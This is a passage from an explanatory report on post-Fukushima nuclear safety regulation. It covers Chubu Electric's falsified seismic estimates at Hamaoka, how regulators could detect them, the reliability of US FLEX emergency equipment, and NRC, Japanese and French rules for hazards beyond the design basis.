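Japan also required new estimates. Under stricter standards adopted after the accident, a company had to satisfy the new Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) about a plant's hazards before restarting it. Chubu Electric, Japan's third-largest power company, has one nuclear plant, Hamaoka, about 200 km west of Tokyo and inside the area where seismologists expect a great earthquake on the Nankai Trough. The plant's working reactors all stopped in 2011 at the government's request. Chubu applied to restart Unit 4 in 2014 and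 Unit 3 in 2015.

Chubu Electric had to estimate the strongest shaking the reactors might face. One method is to fit a curve to records of past earthquakes and read off the shaking expected for a given magnitude and distance. The other is to model the rupture of a particular fault. The computer divides the fault into small patches, simulates them breaking in sequence, and adds up the waves that reach the plant. Nobody knows the fine detail of a future rupture, so the program fills it in at random, and each run produces a different record of shaking.

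Engineers need a single record for each assumed earthquake to calculate its effect on buildings and pipes. At a review meeting in 2019, Chubu Electric told the NRA that it chose this record by running 20 simulations, calculating how strongly each would shake structures at different frequencies, averaging the results, and taking the simulation closest to the average as the "representative wave".

Its staff had in fact used two other methods. According to Kamisawa, who summarised the company's own report of 31 March 2026, since about 2012 they had repeatedly generated sets of 20 waves until one set gave a representative wave close to the one they wanted. From about 2018 they also picked the wave first, then created or selected another 19 so that the chosen wave would appear closest to the average.

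Kamisawa connects the change to a demand from the regulator. In May 2018, the NRA asked Chubu Electric to treat A-17, a fault just west of the plant, as active, and to assume that earthquakes could start 5 km below the surface instead of 8 km. A shallower rupture is closer to the reactors and shakes them harder. Kamisawa guesses that the staff wanted to keep the results from going much above 1,200 gal.

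The published figures are compatible with this guess. In the 2024 slides, the 1,200 gal for Units 1 to 4 comes from the curve fitted to past earthquakes, and the strongest of 23 motions from fault simulations reaches 1,173 gal. Because this is just below 1,200 gal, the simulations did not raise the design value. The two figures could be close by chance, but Tetsuya Toyoda, the head of the company's nuclear department, also thought the intention was probably "to make the seismic motion appear smaller", according to Nuclear Engineering International.

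In its March report, the company found the repeated-set method in at least 105 of 225 assessments. Staff said in interviews that they had picked the wave first in 80 cases, but documents confirmed only three of these. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that a committee of outside lawyers later found improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of the 225. The lawyers could not judge the other 17 because too few records remained, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of 14 September.

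### How far selection can lower the result

Both methods exploit the randomness in the simulations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the peak acceleration of the representative wave varies from one set of 20 to the next with a standard deviation σ of 10 per cent, following a bell curve around the correct value μ. If an engineer makes *n* sets and submits the lowest, the expected result is

E(lowest) = μ − *c*ₙσ

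where *c*ₙ is a constant that grows slowly with the number of sets.

| Sets made | *c*ₙ | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6% too low |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12% too low |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15% too low |
| 20 | 1.87 | 19% too low |
| 100 | 2.51 | 25% too low |

Every set in this example is a genuine output of the program. An inspector who checked the submitted set would find no error, because the bias comes entirely from the engineer discarding the other sets. With ten sets and a bias of 15 per cent, a submitted value of 1,173 gal would correspond to a true value of about 1,380 gal, well above Hamaoka's 1,200. The real bias at Hamaoka depends on how many runs the staff discarded and how much the runs varied.

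Picking individual waves biases the average far more than picking a whole set. Suppose that single simulations vary by 30 per cent. Averages of 20 vary by only 30/√20, or 6.7 per cent, because high and low runs largely cancel out. An engineer who runs three sets of 20 and submits the lowest set intact gets an average about 6 per cent too low. Pooling all 60 and submitting the lowest 20 makes it about 33 per cent too low. The wave closest to that average will still look representative of the submitted set.

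Kamisawa also objects to the procedure the company claimed to follow, calling it only a rough way to assess a plant's earthquake resistance. Even an honestly chosen representative wave describes the average shaking for the assumed rupture, so about half of such ruptures would shake the plant harder. Engineers are supposed to allow for this by assuming more severe ruptures. The staff at Hamaoka were therefore lowering a figure that was already too low to be an upper limit.

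### Why the review did not find it

In September 2023, after a nine-year review, the NRA accepted the design motion of 1,200 gal as "generally appropriate". Its reviewers had questioned Chubu Electric's assumptions about faults and, in 2018, made the company adopt more severe ones. They checked the physics but had only the company's description of how it selected runs, which is where the fraud took place.

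According to Nuclear Engineering International, the NRA learned of the fraud from a tip in February 2025 and demanded documents, and in December Chubu Electric told it that an internal investigation had confirmed misconduct. The company made the matter public on 5 January 2026. The NRA halted the review, and Koshun Yamaoka, the commissioner in charge of earthquake and tsunami data, compared the company's conduct to fabrication in scientific research.

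World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that in 2019 and 2021 senior management dismissed warnings from inside the company about falsified data. Wakasugi (2026), a software engineer's blog post about the lawyers' findings, notes that neither the company's internal helpline nor its system of checks by experts from other departments worked. The lawyers said this was partly because the work was so specialised that few people could judge it, and the company's leaders did not understand what the NRA's review involved.

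The lawyers also looked for a motive. ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how top management made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the team responsible when the review dragged on. Schedule pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because the falsification had begun by about 2012 and the company did not apply for a restart until 2014. The president, Kingo Hayashi, and the chairperson, Satoru Katsuno, both resigned, although neither had a direct link to the manipulation.

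### Checks that would have worked

The fraud could be detected because anyone with the same program and fault model could repeat the simulations. In the invented case, the company submits the lowest of ten sets, which is on average 15 per cent too low. A regulator who makes one fresh set for one assessment learns little, because a new set could easily differ by that much through chance. If the regulator does this for four assessments, the average gap is still about 15 per cent, but chance would typically produce an error of only about 6 per cent in that average. Checking nine assessments would reduce the error to about 4 per cent and leave hardly any doubt, so the regulator would not need to repeat all 225.

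The NRA could also prevent the company from discarding inconvenient runs unnoticed by choosing the random seeds itself. A seed is the starting number from which a simulation program generates its random details, and the same seed always gives the same result. If the NRA supplied 20 seeds for each assessment, a discarded run would leave a gap, and an inspector could reproduce any of the 20 exactly. The company might still choose a weak fault model, but reviewers could see and challenge that choice.

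At a parliamentary hearing on 24 November 2026, Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member, cited the lawyers' report as evidence that Chubu Electric's staff had most feared an independent recalculation by the NRA, and that some of the fraud would not have happened if the NRA had carried out such checks. *Shimbun Akahata* (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper, reports that the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, answered that the authority was considering whether to make companies keep important data traceable, but that it would not do its own recalculations.

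Requiring traceable data would help, since missing records prevented the lawyers from judging 17 assessments. But it is a weaker safeguard than recalculation because it relies on the company to record the runs it later discards, and a company willing to lie about its method could keep an incomplete record. The rule would work much better if inspectors sometimes reproduced the results without warning.

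None of this would have corrected the estimate at Fukushima Daiichi, where investigators found a bad assumption rather than invented data. Rerunning TEPCO's simulations would have given 5.7 m again. A reviewer who read the calculations and asked where the assumed earthquake came from would have found that the JSCE method's list of zones had no source at the trench off Fukushima. Hamaoka needed a different kind of audit, but both kinds require the regulator to see more than the final figure.

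### The state of the Hamaoka case

Chubu Electric decided on 14 September 2026 to withdraw its applications for Units 3 and 4 and filed the papers on 25 September. Japan Today's *Chubu Electric withdraws applications for Hamaoka nuclear reactors restart* quotes Hayashi: "it would be inappropriate to let the original applications stand". The company intends to apply again after reforming its nuclear division.

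Chubu Electric gave the industry minister an improvement plan on 26 November and announced measures against seven former executives, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026). A former head of the nuclear civil engineering department is to return half of two years' salary. The company asked Katsuno, who was president when the misconduct occurred, to return half of six months' pay.

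The NRA's secretariat has finished its own inspection. Xinhua, citing Japanese media, reported on 1 December 2026 that the secretariat had found a breach of the safety rules that could have led to a serious accident, and had rated it at the most severe of four levels. The authorities expect to penalise the company before the end of the year.

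## Building protection that does not depend on the estimate

Even a tsunami estimate that passes every check can be too low. US nuclear plants therefore keep portable pumps, generators and hoses for events larger than those in their design basis. The industry calls its plans for using them FLEX, short for "diverse and flexible coping strategies". France chose fixed, heavily protected equipment instead.

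The plans follow the *Diverse and Flexible Coping Strategies (FLEX) Implementation Guide* (NEI 12-06, 2012), which the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association, wrote after Fukushima. Planners assume that every reactor on the site has lost the grid, the emergency generators, and the pumps that normally bring in cooling water, whatever the cause. Then they work out how to keep the fuel cool for as long as necessary. Events beyond the design basis have no upper limit, so nobody can plan for each one, but the most dangerous ones threaten the fuel in the same way, by cutting off power and cooling. Planners can therefore prepare for that loss without knowing whether a tsunami will be 6 m or 15 m high.

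The assumed damage is still milder than what happened at Fukushima Daiichi. Planners may assume that nothing else breaks by chance, and that equipment built to withstand the design basis still works. This includes the batteries, the inverters that turn battery power into AC, and the switchgear, if the plant protects them to its normal standard. In March 2011 the flood disabled switchgear and, in three units, the battery supply. The NRC's *Flexible Mitigation Strategies for Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2016) therefore adds a fallback for a plant that loses even its battery-fed AC power. Operators go straight to a cooling pump that needs no AC power and run it by hand, and staff read the key instruments with a portable meter.

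### Installed equipment, portable equipment and outside help

For the first hours, operators rely on equipment already in place, mainly batteries and pumps driven by the reactor's own steam. Each plant calculates how long it can last this way. Operators can extend the time by disconnecting everything the batteries do not have to supply (load shedding). For example, disconnecting half the load makes an eight-hour battery last roughly 16 hours. Operators have to keep some instruments on to see whether water still covers the fuel, but engineers writing in Nuclear Engineering International in 2013 warned that leaving too many on would drain the batteries.

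Before the installed equipment stops working, crews bring portable pumps and generators from storage and attach them at connection points installed in advance. Each function has a main connection and an alternate one, in case debris or damage blocks the first. Crews must be able to reach at least one of the two through buildings that can survive an earthquake. They also need a protected vehicle to tow the equipment and a way to open the storage doors without power.

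Plants must keep one more set of equipment than they have reactors, a rule known as N+1. A site with three reactors needs four sets. For hoses and cables, the spare stock must be 10 per cent of the total length or enough to replace the longest single run. A plant can store the sets in one strong building or far enough apart that a single tornado is unlikely to destroy them all. NRC guidance allows the spare set to be out of service for up to 90 days, which leaves the site with only one set per reactor during that time.

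The plans must work with the smallest crew the site allows on a shift, although planners may assume that everyone on site is fit to help. Plants check that crews can finish each task in time. The NRC accepts this validation as evidence that the work is feasible, but not that it is reliable. A crew that can connect a pump in two hours on a dry afternoon may take much longer, or make a mistake, on a flooded site at night.

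Additional equipment comes from two national centres, in Memphis and Phoenix. An alliance of industry companies called SAFER runs them. *National SAFER Response Centers*, an industry white paper from 2014, sets out the delivery plan:

- A duty officer takes the plant's request at any hour, and staff report to the control centre within an hour.
- Trucks have about 16 hours on the road. At 45 miles an hour they can cover 720 miles, and equipment for more distant plants goes by air.
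- The first item reaches the site within 24 hours of the request.
- If the roads are impassable, helicopters carry the equipment from a staging area 25 to 35 miles away. Each item therefore weighs no more than about 8,000 pounds (3.6 tonnes).

The helicopters are a weak point because commercial operators keep them busy, and they could be anywhere in North America when a plant needs them. SAFER would call several companies while the plant asked state and federal agencies for help.

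The NRC watched two partly simulated deliveries in 2014, one by road from Memphis to the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and one by air from Phoenix to the Surry plant in Virginia. It reported that both met the 24-hour limit. SAFER simulated the long journeys, which made the tests weaker. According to the white paper, one pump was already at the staging area near Three Mile Island and another was already on the site at Surry. The exercises mainly tested communications, the handover and, at Three Mile Island, the last stretch of road. SAFER timed the loading of trucks and aircraft separately.

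The exercises exposed some practical gaps. NRC staff noted, in an account republished by Kearney (2014), that it was unclear who would unload the equipment and where its first tank of fuel would come from. SAFER added the details to its plans. The NRC now inspects the programme every three years, alternating between the two centres, so each centre has an inspection every six years.

### A timeline for Palo Verde

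Palo Verde, 50 miles west of Phoenix, has three pressurised water reactors. In this design, the water around the fuel stays in a closed loop and passes its heat to separate water in steam generators. Boiling that separate water removes the decay heat for as long as someone can replace the water that boils off. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the plant can last 36 hours on installed equipment. The other times in the table come from the industry's general guidance.

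| Time after the loss of power | What happens |
|---|---|
| Immediately | The reactors shut down. Steam-driven pumps feed water to the steam generators, and batteries supply the instruments |
| First hour | Operators make sure that the steam-driven pumps are working, and start shedding battery loads |
| By 36 hours | Crews connect portable pumps to the steam generators, reactor cooling loops and fuel pools, and portable generators to the electrical system |
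| 24 hours after the request | The first item arrives from a national centre |
| Until repairs are complete | Equipment from the centre backs up the plant's own and replaces what breaks |

The plant's owner fitted connections for all of this, including two new earthquake-resistant pipes into each spent fuel pool. Crews also have to top up the reactors' cooling loops, because the water in them shrinks as it cools and leaks slowly through pump seals. The added water must contain boron, which absorbs neutrons and keeps the chain reaction from restarting. Over time, the steam generators could use up all the clean water on the site. Dirty water can clog their tubes, so engineers rank the available sources in advance and work out when crews will have to start filtering.

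If staff call for help at once, the first outside item arrives 12 hours before the installed equipment is expected to fail. A plant whose installed equipment could last only six hours would depend entirely on the machines on its own site for most of the first day.

### What portable equipment could have changed at Fukushima Daiichi

The operators had very different amounts of time to respond at the three reactors that melted down. The table assumes that TEPCO had kept FLEX equipment on the original cliff, about 35 m above O.P., where the water could not reach it.

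| Unit | Core damage began after | What the equipment could have done | What would have hindered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 7 hours | Restore control power and pump in water | Debris, dead instruments, and cooling valves shut inside the containment |
| 3 | 36 to 50 hours | Recharge the batteries, so that operators could lower the pressure and pump in water | Damage and radiation from Unit 1 |
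| 2 | 75 to 85 hours | Power the instruments and have a pump ready before the steam-driven one failed | Explosions at Units 1 and 3 |

Pumps alone would not have been enough, because a fire pump cannot push water into a reactor at high pressure, and operators need battery power and compressed air to open the valves that lower the pressure. Small, well-placed battery supplies might therefore have helped more than large generators, which need working switchgear to deliver their power. Two generators survived at Units 2 and 4 but were useless, and a FLEX generator would have been too unless TEPCO had also put its connection points above the water.

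A prepared crew would probably have had enough time to save Units 2 and 3, but probably not Unit 1. Without instruments, Unit 1's operators did not know that its cooling had stopped, and the crew would have had to cross a dark site covered in debris while aftershocks continued. The radiation and the explosion at Unit 1 made the other two units harder to save. Crews are supposed to use FLEX equipment before any fuel melts, and on a site with several reactors, the first meltdown can block work on the others.

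Outside supplies would have arrived too late for Unit 1. The US target for the first delivery is 24 hours, and a delivery that took that long would have reached the site at about the time the building exploded.

### How often the machines fail

Reactor owners have collected test records from 99 US plants. *FLEX Equipment Data Collection and Analysis* (Degonish, 2022) counts failures up to about 2019. *FLEX Equipment Reliability Data* (Linthicum and Powell) summarises the results and multiplies the hourly failure rates by 24. This gives the expected number of failures in a day's running, which is 0.25 for a generator and 0.37 for a pump. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22 per cent, for a generator and 31 per cent for a pump.

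| | Portable diesel generators | Portable diesel pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 180 | 256 |
| Failures to start | 67 in 1,549 attempts (4.3%) | 75 in 2,236 attempts (3.4%) |
| Failures while running | 9 in 937 hours | 16 in 1,065 hours |
| Chance of failing during 24 hours of running | 22% | 31% |
| Chance of failing to start or to run for 24 hours | 25% | 33% |

If a reactor needs one generator and one pump, the chance that both start and run for a day is 0.75 × 0.67, or about 50 per cent. With a spare of each, the chance rises to 83 per cent. The spare helps less on a larger site because more reactors share it. At a site with three reactors, four generators and four pumps, the chance that all three reactors have a working generator and pump throughout the day is about 43 per cent.

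Those figures are probably too pessimistic, because they assume that nobody repairs or replaces a failed machine. Degonish counted some dead starter batteries as failures even though staff could have dealt with them in under 15 minutes, and the records may include early faults in new equipment. The running data are also very limited. The generators had run for an average of about five hours each, with only nine failures, so the true chance of one failing within a day could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 35 per cent. Linthicum and Powell found the rates higher than expected and hope they will fall as plants correct the early faults.

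In slides on a draft of the data, the NRC also noted that portable diesel generators failed to start three times as often as installed ones, and failed while running five times as often. Using them still makes sense as a last resort, when the alternative is having no generator.

The records contain no evidence about performance in an emergency. Degonish notes that plants had used the machines only for testing and maintenance, and *Operational Guidance to Improve Industry Benefit of Alternate Equipment and Strategies* (Loesch, Sallade and Robertson, 2022) describes them as "rarely utilized". Test failures also leave out crew mistakes, blocked routes and damaged connections, all of which a plant would need to include to estimate the chance that FLEX fails.

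### When the same event disables the backup

The larger problem is that whatever disables a plant's installed equipment may also disable its FLEX equipment. Suppose that FLEX fails 10 per cent of the time for reasons of its own, and that 30 per cent of the severe events that call for it also put it out of action. It then fails in

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.37

or 37 per cent of those events. The first term covers the events that disable FLEX directly, and the second covers its ordinary failures in the rest. An analyst who left out the shared cause would have estimated 10 per cent.

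The next table shows how various improvements would change the result, assuming that events severe enough to melt the fuel without FLEX occur once in 10,000 years.

| Severe events that also disable FLEX | FLEX fails for other reasons | Total failures | Fuel melts once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 100,000 years |
| 30% | 10% | 37% | 27,000 years |
| 30% | 1% | 31% | 33,000 years |
| 15% | 10% | 24% | 43,000 years |
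| 5% | 10% | 15% | 69,000 years |

Making the machines ten times more reliable reduces total failures only from 37 to 31 per cent, while halving the share of events that disable FLEX reduces total failures to 24 per cent. Beyond a certain point, a plant gains more by moving one set of equipment to a safer place than by buying better pumps or a second spare.

The 30 per cent is invented, and nobody can measure the real figure from tests in good weather. The real figure also varies with the hazard. An ice storm that brings down power lines may leave the FLEX equipment untouched, while a large flood could cover the machines, the connection points and the road between them. An average over all hazards can therefore be much lower than the figure for the hazard that matters most at a particular site.

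These numbers matter beyond emergency planning because plants can include FLEX in their probabilistic risk assessments, which calculate how often an accident is expected. Linthicum and Powell explain that this can give a plant more margin when it applies to keep safety equipment out of service for longer, or when the NRC judges how serious a fault was. A plant that uses that margin for longer repairs loses some of the safety that FLEX added, and if it has also ignored shared failures, it may lose more than FLEX added. Loesch and colleagues advise removing the credit for FLEX from the calculation whenever the portable equipment is unavailable, but a plant can do this only if it knows the equipment is unavailable.

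### The flood estimate decides where the equipment stands

Planners can decide what FLEX must do without estimating the size of the flood, but they need that estimate to decide where to store the equipment. The US rule *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires plants to reasonably protect the equipment against natural events "equivalent in magnitude to the phenomena assumed for developing the design basis". The rule therefore requires protection only against floods up to the design basis, even though plants buy the equipment for floods above it.

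NEI 12-06 is somewhat stricter. It calls for plants to store the equipment above the level in their most recent flood analysis, in a building that keeps the water out, or in a place where crews would have time to move it before the flood arrives. The last option is reasonable for a river that rises over several days but not for a tsunami, which gives little warning. A "dry" site can skip these steps.

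Fukushima Daiichi would probably have counted as a dry site, because its main buildings stood on ground at 10 m or higher and TEPCO's tsunami estimate was 6.1 m. The company could have parked every pump and generator beside the reactors of Units 1 to 4 and still followed the guide, but the tsunami flooded that area to a depth of 4 to 5 m. Two storage buildings at opposite ends of that area would have met the rule on separation, but both would have flooded.

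The same weakness could exist in the United States, where new flood estimates exceeded the design basis in at least one respect at 54 of about 60 plants. A 2016 version of the rule would have required owners to address the higher levels, but the rule in force does not. Owners can still choose to protect FLEX to a higher flood level than the reactors. An NRC template for checking the plans lists the FLEX flood level separately from the plant's own and includes a check of whether the FLEX level covers the new estimate.

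An estimate of the worst case also determines how much equipment the national centres hold. The industry grouped US plants by region and concluded that one event would affect no more than four reactors, so each centre has enough standard equipment for four. Together the two centres could supply eight reactors, but the 2011 tsunami flooded safety equipment at both of TEPCO's Fukushima plants, which had ten reactors between them.

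The argument that FLEX has too little protection is strong for floods and weaker for earthquakes. NEI 12-06 allows plants to keep the equipment in a building that meets ordinary construction standards, or outdoors if nothing can fall on it. A generator on a trailer can survive shaking well above the design level, and a collapsing roof may endanger it more than the shaking itself. But it stops at once if submerged. A plant with high ground nearby can avoid most of that risk by keeping one complete set of equipment there, with its own fuel and a route down to connection points above the likely water level. The original cliff at Fukushima Daiichi would have been such a place.

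### Whether the equipment is worth its cost

The national centres are fairly cheap. GlobeNewswire's *Nuclear Industry Opens Memphis Response Center to Enhance Plant Safety* (2014), an industry press release, puts the cost of each at about $40 million to set up and $4 million a year to run. Split among the 100 reactors then operating, the two centres cost about $800,000 per reactor to set up and $80,000 a year to run, or $2.4 million over 20 years. Each plant also pays for its own machines, storage buildings, new pipework, training and maintenance.

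The benefit depends on how often a reactor would need the equipment. Suppose that a meltdown costs $100 billion and that FLEX prevents 63 per cent of those that would otherwise happen, as in the 37 per cent example. If such events come once in 10,000 years, the expected saving over 20 years is

0.0001 × 20 × 0.63 × $100 billion = $126 million

per reactor. If they come once in a million years, it is $1.26 million, which would not cover even the reactor's share of the national centres. Someone who trusts the existing design basis can therefore reasonably consider FLEX poor value, and someone who doubts it can consider the same equipment a bargain. The design of FLEX avoids the question of how often extreme events occur, but a calculation of its value cannot.

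There are two reasons to lean towards paying. First, underestimating the frequency is likely to lose an owner more money than overestimating it. If an owner considers once in 10,000 years and once in a million years equally likely to be the true frequency, the average expected saving is still about $64 million. Second, the equipment has everyday uses. Palo Verde's owner keeps FLEX machines ready during maintenance shutdowns, when some of the installed equipment is out of service, and reports that this has reduced the risk and length of the shutdowns.

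## Deciding what regulators should require beyond the design basis

US plants keep FLEX equipment because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered them to in 2012. The order did not settle what an owner must do after learning that a flood or earthquake could be larger than the plant's designers assumed. The United States decides this plant by plant, Japan makes owners meet the new estimate, and France requires a small set of equipment built for hazards well above the design basis. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a frequency below which owners could ignore most events.

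### From the task force to the 2012 orders

The NRC set up a task force of senior staff soon after the accident. In July 2011 the task force reported that US plants posed no imminent risk, but that the NRC should add explicit requirements for events beyond the design basis. It made 12 recommendations. According to the 2019 notice that added section 50.155 to the Code of Federal Regulations, the NRC sent two orders to every plant on 12 March 2012. One required strategies for keeping fuel cool indefinitely without the plant's installed AC power. The other required a reliable gauge of the water level in the pools that hold used fuel. On the same day, the NRC separately asked owners for new flood and earthquake estimates. As a result, many owners planned their FLEX strategies before they had the new estimates.

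An order binds only the plants that receive it, so the NRC set out to write a rule that would also cover future plants. It published a proposal in November 2015, received 20 sets of comments, and had a final draft ready in December 2016.

### The backfit test

The NRC has limited its own power to impose backfits, which are new requirements for plants that already hold a licence. Under section 50.109 of its regulations, it must normally show that the change would make the public substantially safer and that the gain justifies the cost. It can skip the cost comparison if the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, the legal minimum for every plant. The NRC used this exception for the 2012 order on mitigation strategies, so it did not have to show that the safety gain from FLEX justified the cost.

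The test protects owners from having to make repeated expensive changes that bring little benefit. It is weaker for external hazards because the benefit depends on how often the hazard occurs, which is uncertain. As with FLEX, the same protection can look like poor value or a bargain depending on the assumed frequency, so an owner who uses an outdated flood estimate will tend to conclude that the protection is not worth buying.

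NRC staff reasoned similarly when they prepared the 2016 draft of section 50.155 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The 2015 proposal would have required plants to be able to estimate radiation doses when several reactors or fuel pools leaked at once. The staff removed this requirement because they considered such events too rare for it to improve safety substantially. Yet three reactors had released radioactive material at Fukushima Daiichi five years earlier. US plants had already installed the software for these estimates and committed to keeping it, so the change probably made little practical difference.

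### What the commissioners removed in 2019

The draft still went well beyond the 2012 orders. In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to cut it back.

| | Staff draft, 2016 | Final rule, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies for losing AC power and normal cooling | Yes | Yes |
| Gauges in fuel pools | Yes | Yes |
| Staff training | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to address re-evaluated floods and earthquakes | Yes | No |
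| Drills | First within four years, then every eight | No |
| Rules on command and control in an accident | Yes | No |
| One-time cost to all plants and the NRC | $128 million | $7.2 million |

The duty to address re-evaluated hazards accounted for most of the draft's cost, although the staff let owners choose whether to change their strategies, protect the equipment better or make a case based on risk. Owners also did not have to assume the same damage as in their standard plan.

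The majority (Kristine Svinicki, Annie Caputo and David Wright) held that the 2012 orders already provided adequate protection, so any further requirement had to pass the backfit test. They told the staff to keep reviewing the new hazard estimates plant by plant and to use the normal procedures if a licence needed changing. The staff, by contrast, had maintained in the draft that none of its provisions was a backfit.

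Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns dissented. Baran objected that plants would have to prepare only for the hazards engineers had calculated decades earlier, using much less advanced science, even though their owners had just spent years producing better estimates.

Reviewing each plant separately makes some sense, because a few extra centimetres of rainwater and several extra metres of river water need different responses. The cost argument is less convincing. The final rule was about $121 million cheaper than the draft, or $1.9 million per site for about 65 sites. If a meltdown costs $100 billion and the plants run for another 20 years, spending the extra $1.9 million at each site would be worthwhile if it lowered the yearly chance of a meltdown there by one in a million.

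Sites vary widely around this average, and the staff warned that higher levels of protection could cost much more. But the final rule does not require plants to move portable pumps that the new flood would cover, although moving them to higher ground is one of the cheapest improvements available.

The loss of the drills matters because crews rarely use FLEX equipment in normal work. Some commenters had wanted a drill every year or two. The staff chose one every eight years, partly to avoid taking time away from preparing for more likely accidents.

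### How Japan and France treat new estimates

Japan changed its law in 2012 to require licensed plants to meet current safety standards, even if the standards changed after the plants were built. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) brought its first standards into force in July 2013. Every owner had to calculate a new design tsunami, protect the plant against it and pass a review before restarting. The NRA does not have to show that a change it requires is worth its cost. In November 2024 it refused to let Unit 2 at the Tsuruga plant restart because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor.

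The NRA can also act on new knowledge after a plant has passed its review. In 2019, research on an ancient eruption of Mount Daisen, in western Japan, indicated that more ash could fall on three of Kansai Electric's plants than the company had assumed. The NRA ordered the company to revise its estimate, but let the reactors keep running because it saw no sign of an imminent eruption. With the same power, NISA could have ordered TEPCO in 2009 to plan for a higher tsunami without first proving that one would come.

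Japan's approach also has drawbacks. The reviews are slow, and ten years after the accident only nine reactors had restarted. A duty to use the latest estimate does not help if the estimate is false, as at Hamaoka.

France's regulator decided in 2012 that every nuclear plant needed a "hardened core" of fixed equipment that would survive hazards well beyond the design basis. The core includes an extra diesel generator for each reactor, an emergency water supply and a protected crisis centre. EDF, which owns the plants, also set up a rapid-response force of about 300 people at four regional bases. The force is supposed to reach any plant within 12 hours and be fully operational within 24.

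Fixed equipment can start working much sooner than equipment that crews must tow into place and connect. That speed would have been valuable at Unit 1 of Fukushima Daiichi, where crews had the least time to act. But fixed equipment must be built for a hazard of a stated size. For earthquakes, the French regulator required the hardened core to withstand shaking at least 50 per cent above the plant's design level, and at least as strong as shaking expected once in 20,000 years.

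A margin of 50 per cent would not have raised TEPCO's tsunami estimate to the level of the reactor buildings. The frequency requirement could have given a higher figure only if the hazard curve included the right earthquakes. The mobile force therefore matters as a second layer of protection in case the hazard also exceeds the hardened core's limits.

### The 2026 proposal to classify events by frequency

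In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the NRC to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" so that safety reviews would concentrate on credible risks. The NRC's response is part of a much larger proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. Existing regulations often refer to "design basis events" but give no general definition of them. Reviewers have relied on a standard list for large water-cooled reactors, which fits some newer designs badly.

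The proposal classifies each event by the frequency of its initiating event, the first thing to go wrong, such as a broken pipe. The NRC's *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026), a transcript of a July meeting with the agency's independent safety advisers, gives the thresholds and explains how engineers would treat each class.

| Frequency of the initiating event | Class | Analysis |
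|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 a year or more | Design-basis event | Conservative methods, to show that safety-grade equipment can cope |
| From 1 in a million up to 1 in 10,000 a year | Beyond-design-basis event | Realistic assumptions; engineers may count on any equipment that the event leaves working |
| Less than 1 in a million a year | None | None, unless another regulation requires it |

For the middle class, engineers would also have to evaluate the main uncertainties and any cliff-edge effects, according to the NRC's slides from an August public meeting, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). According to the advisers' draft letter, engineers would also have to show adequate defence in depth and sufficient safety margins.

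Any single control input by an operator that could lead to an undesirable state would also count as a design-basis event, regardless of its frequency. The frequency thresholds are in a draft guide rather than the rule, so an applicant could argue for different ones. Companies applying for new reactors would have to use the definitions starting six months after the rule took effect, and owners of existing plants could choose to. Existing requirements for particular events, such as a station blackout, would remain.

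The NRC used the frequency of the initiating event, rather than that of the whole chain of failures that follows, because data on it are easier to find and applicants would not need a full probabilistic risk assessment. But the threshold does not reflect how bad the outcome would be. Whether events fall below it also depends on how engineers group them. If 50 kinds of event each occur once in two million years, each falls below the lowest threshold, but together they occur once in 40,000 years. The draft guide therefore includes advice on grouping.

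### How the thresholds would have worked at Fukushima Daiichi

The NRC already uses frequencies to choose the size of the flood, wind or earthquake that a plant must withstand. A tsunami is a useful test of the new classes because each height on a hazard curve has its own frequency.

Sugino and colleagues reconstructed the old hazard curve from forecasts made before the accident. On that curve, a tsunami with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year was 5 m high in water 150 m deep. Near the shore, that is roughly 10 m, the height of the ground at Units 1 to 4. The frequency falls in the proposal's middle class, so the proposal would have required engineers to look for cliff edges at about that height, and they could hardly have missed the generators and switchgear in the basements. This rough calculation suggests that TEPCO could have found the plant's main weakness even with a badly mistaken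 curve.

On the same curve, however, the 2011 tsunami had a frequency below 1 in a million a year, so an owner would not have had to analyse it. The lowest threshold relies on the rare end of the curve, where estimates are least reliable. On the later curve, which included the possibility of neighbouring fault segments breaking together, the same tsunami would have been a design-basis event.

To guard against such errors, engineers would compare the thresholds with the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on an event's frequency rather than the best estimate, according to the advisers' draft letter. Suppose experts give a weight of 90 per cent to a model that predicts a flood once in two million years, and 10 per cent to one that predicts it once in 1,000 years. The upper bound comes from the second model, so the flood becomes a design-basis event.

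If the experts reduce the second model's weight to 4 per cent, the upper bound follows the first model and the flood drops out of the analysis. The mean frequency is still

0.96 × 0.0000005 + 0.04 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00004

or about once in 25,000 years, which is 40 times the lowest threshold. A small change in expert opinion can therefore move the flood from the strictest treatment to none. Requiring engineers to check the mean as well as the upper bound would prevent this.

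### The arguments over the proposal

Supporters want clearer rules and fewer disputes over exemptions. NRC staff told the advisers that the staff often lose time debating whether a new design needs an exemption from rules written for older reactors. Jon Facemire of the Nuclear Energy Institute called the thresholds reasonable and in line with precedent. The NRC estimates that the whole proposed rule, which includes the thresholds, would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion.

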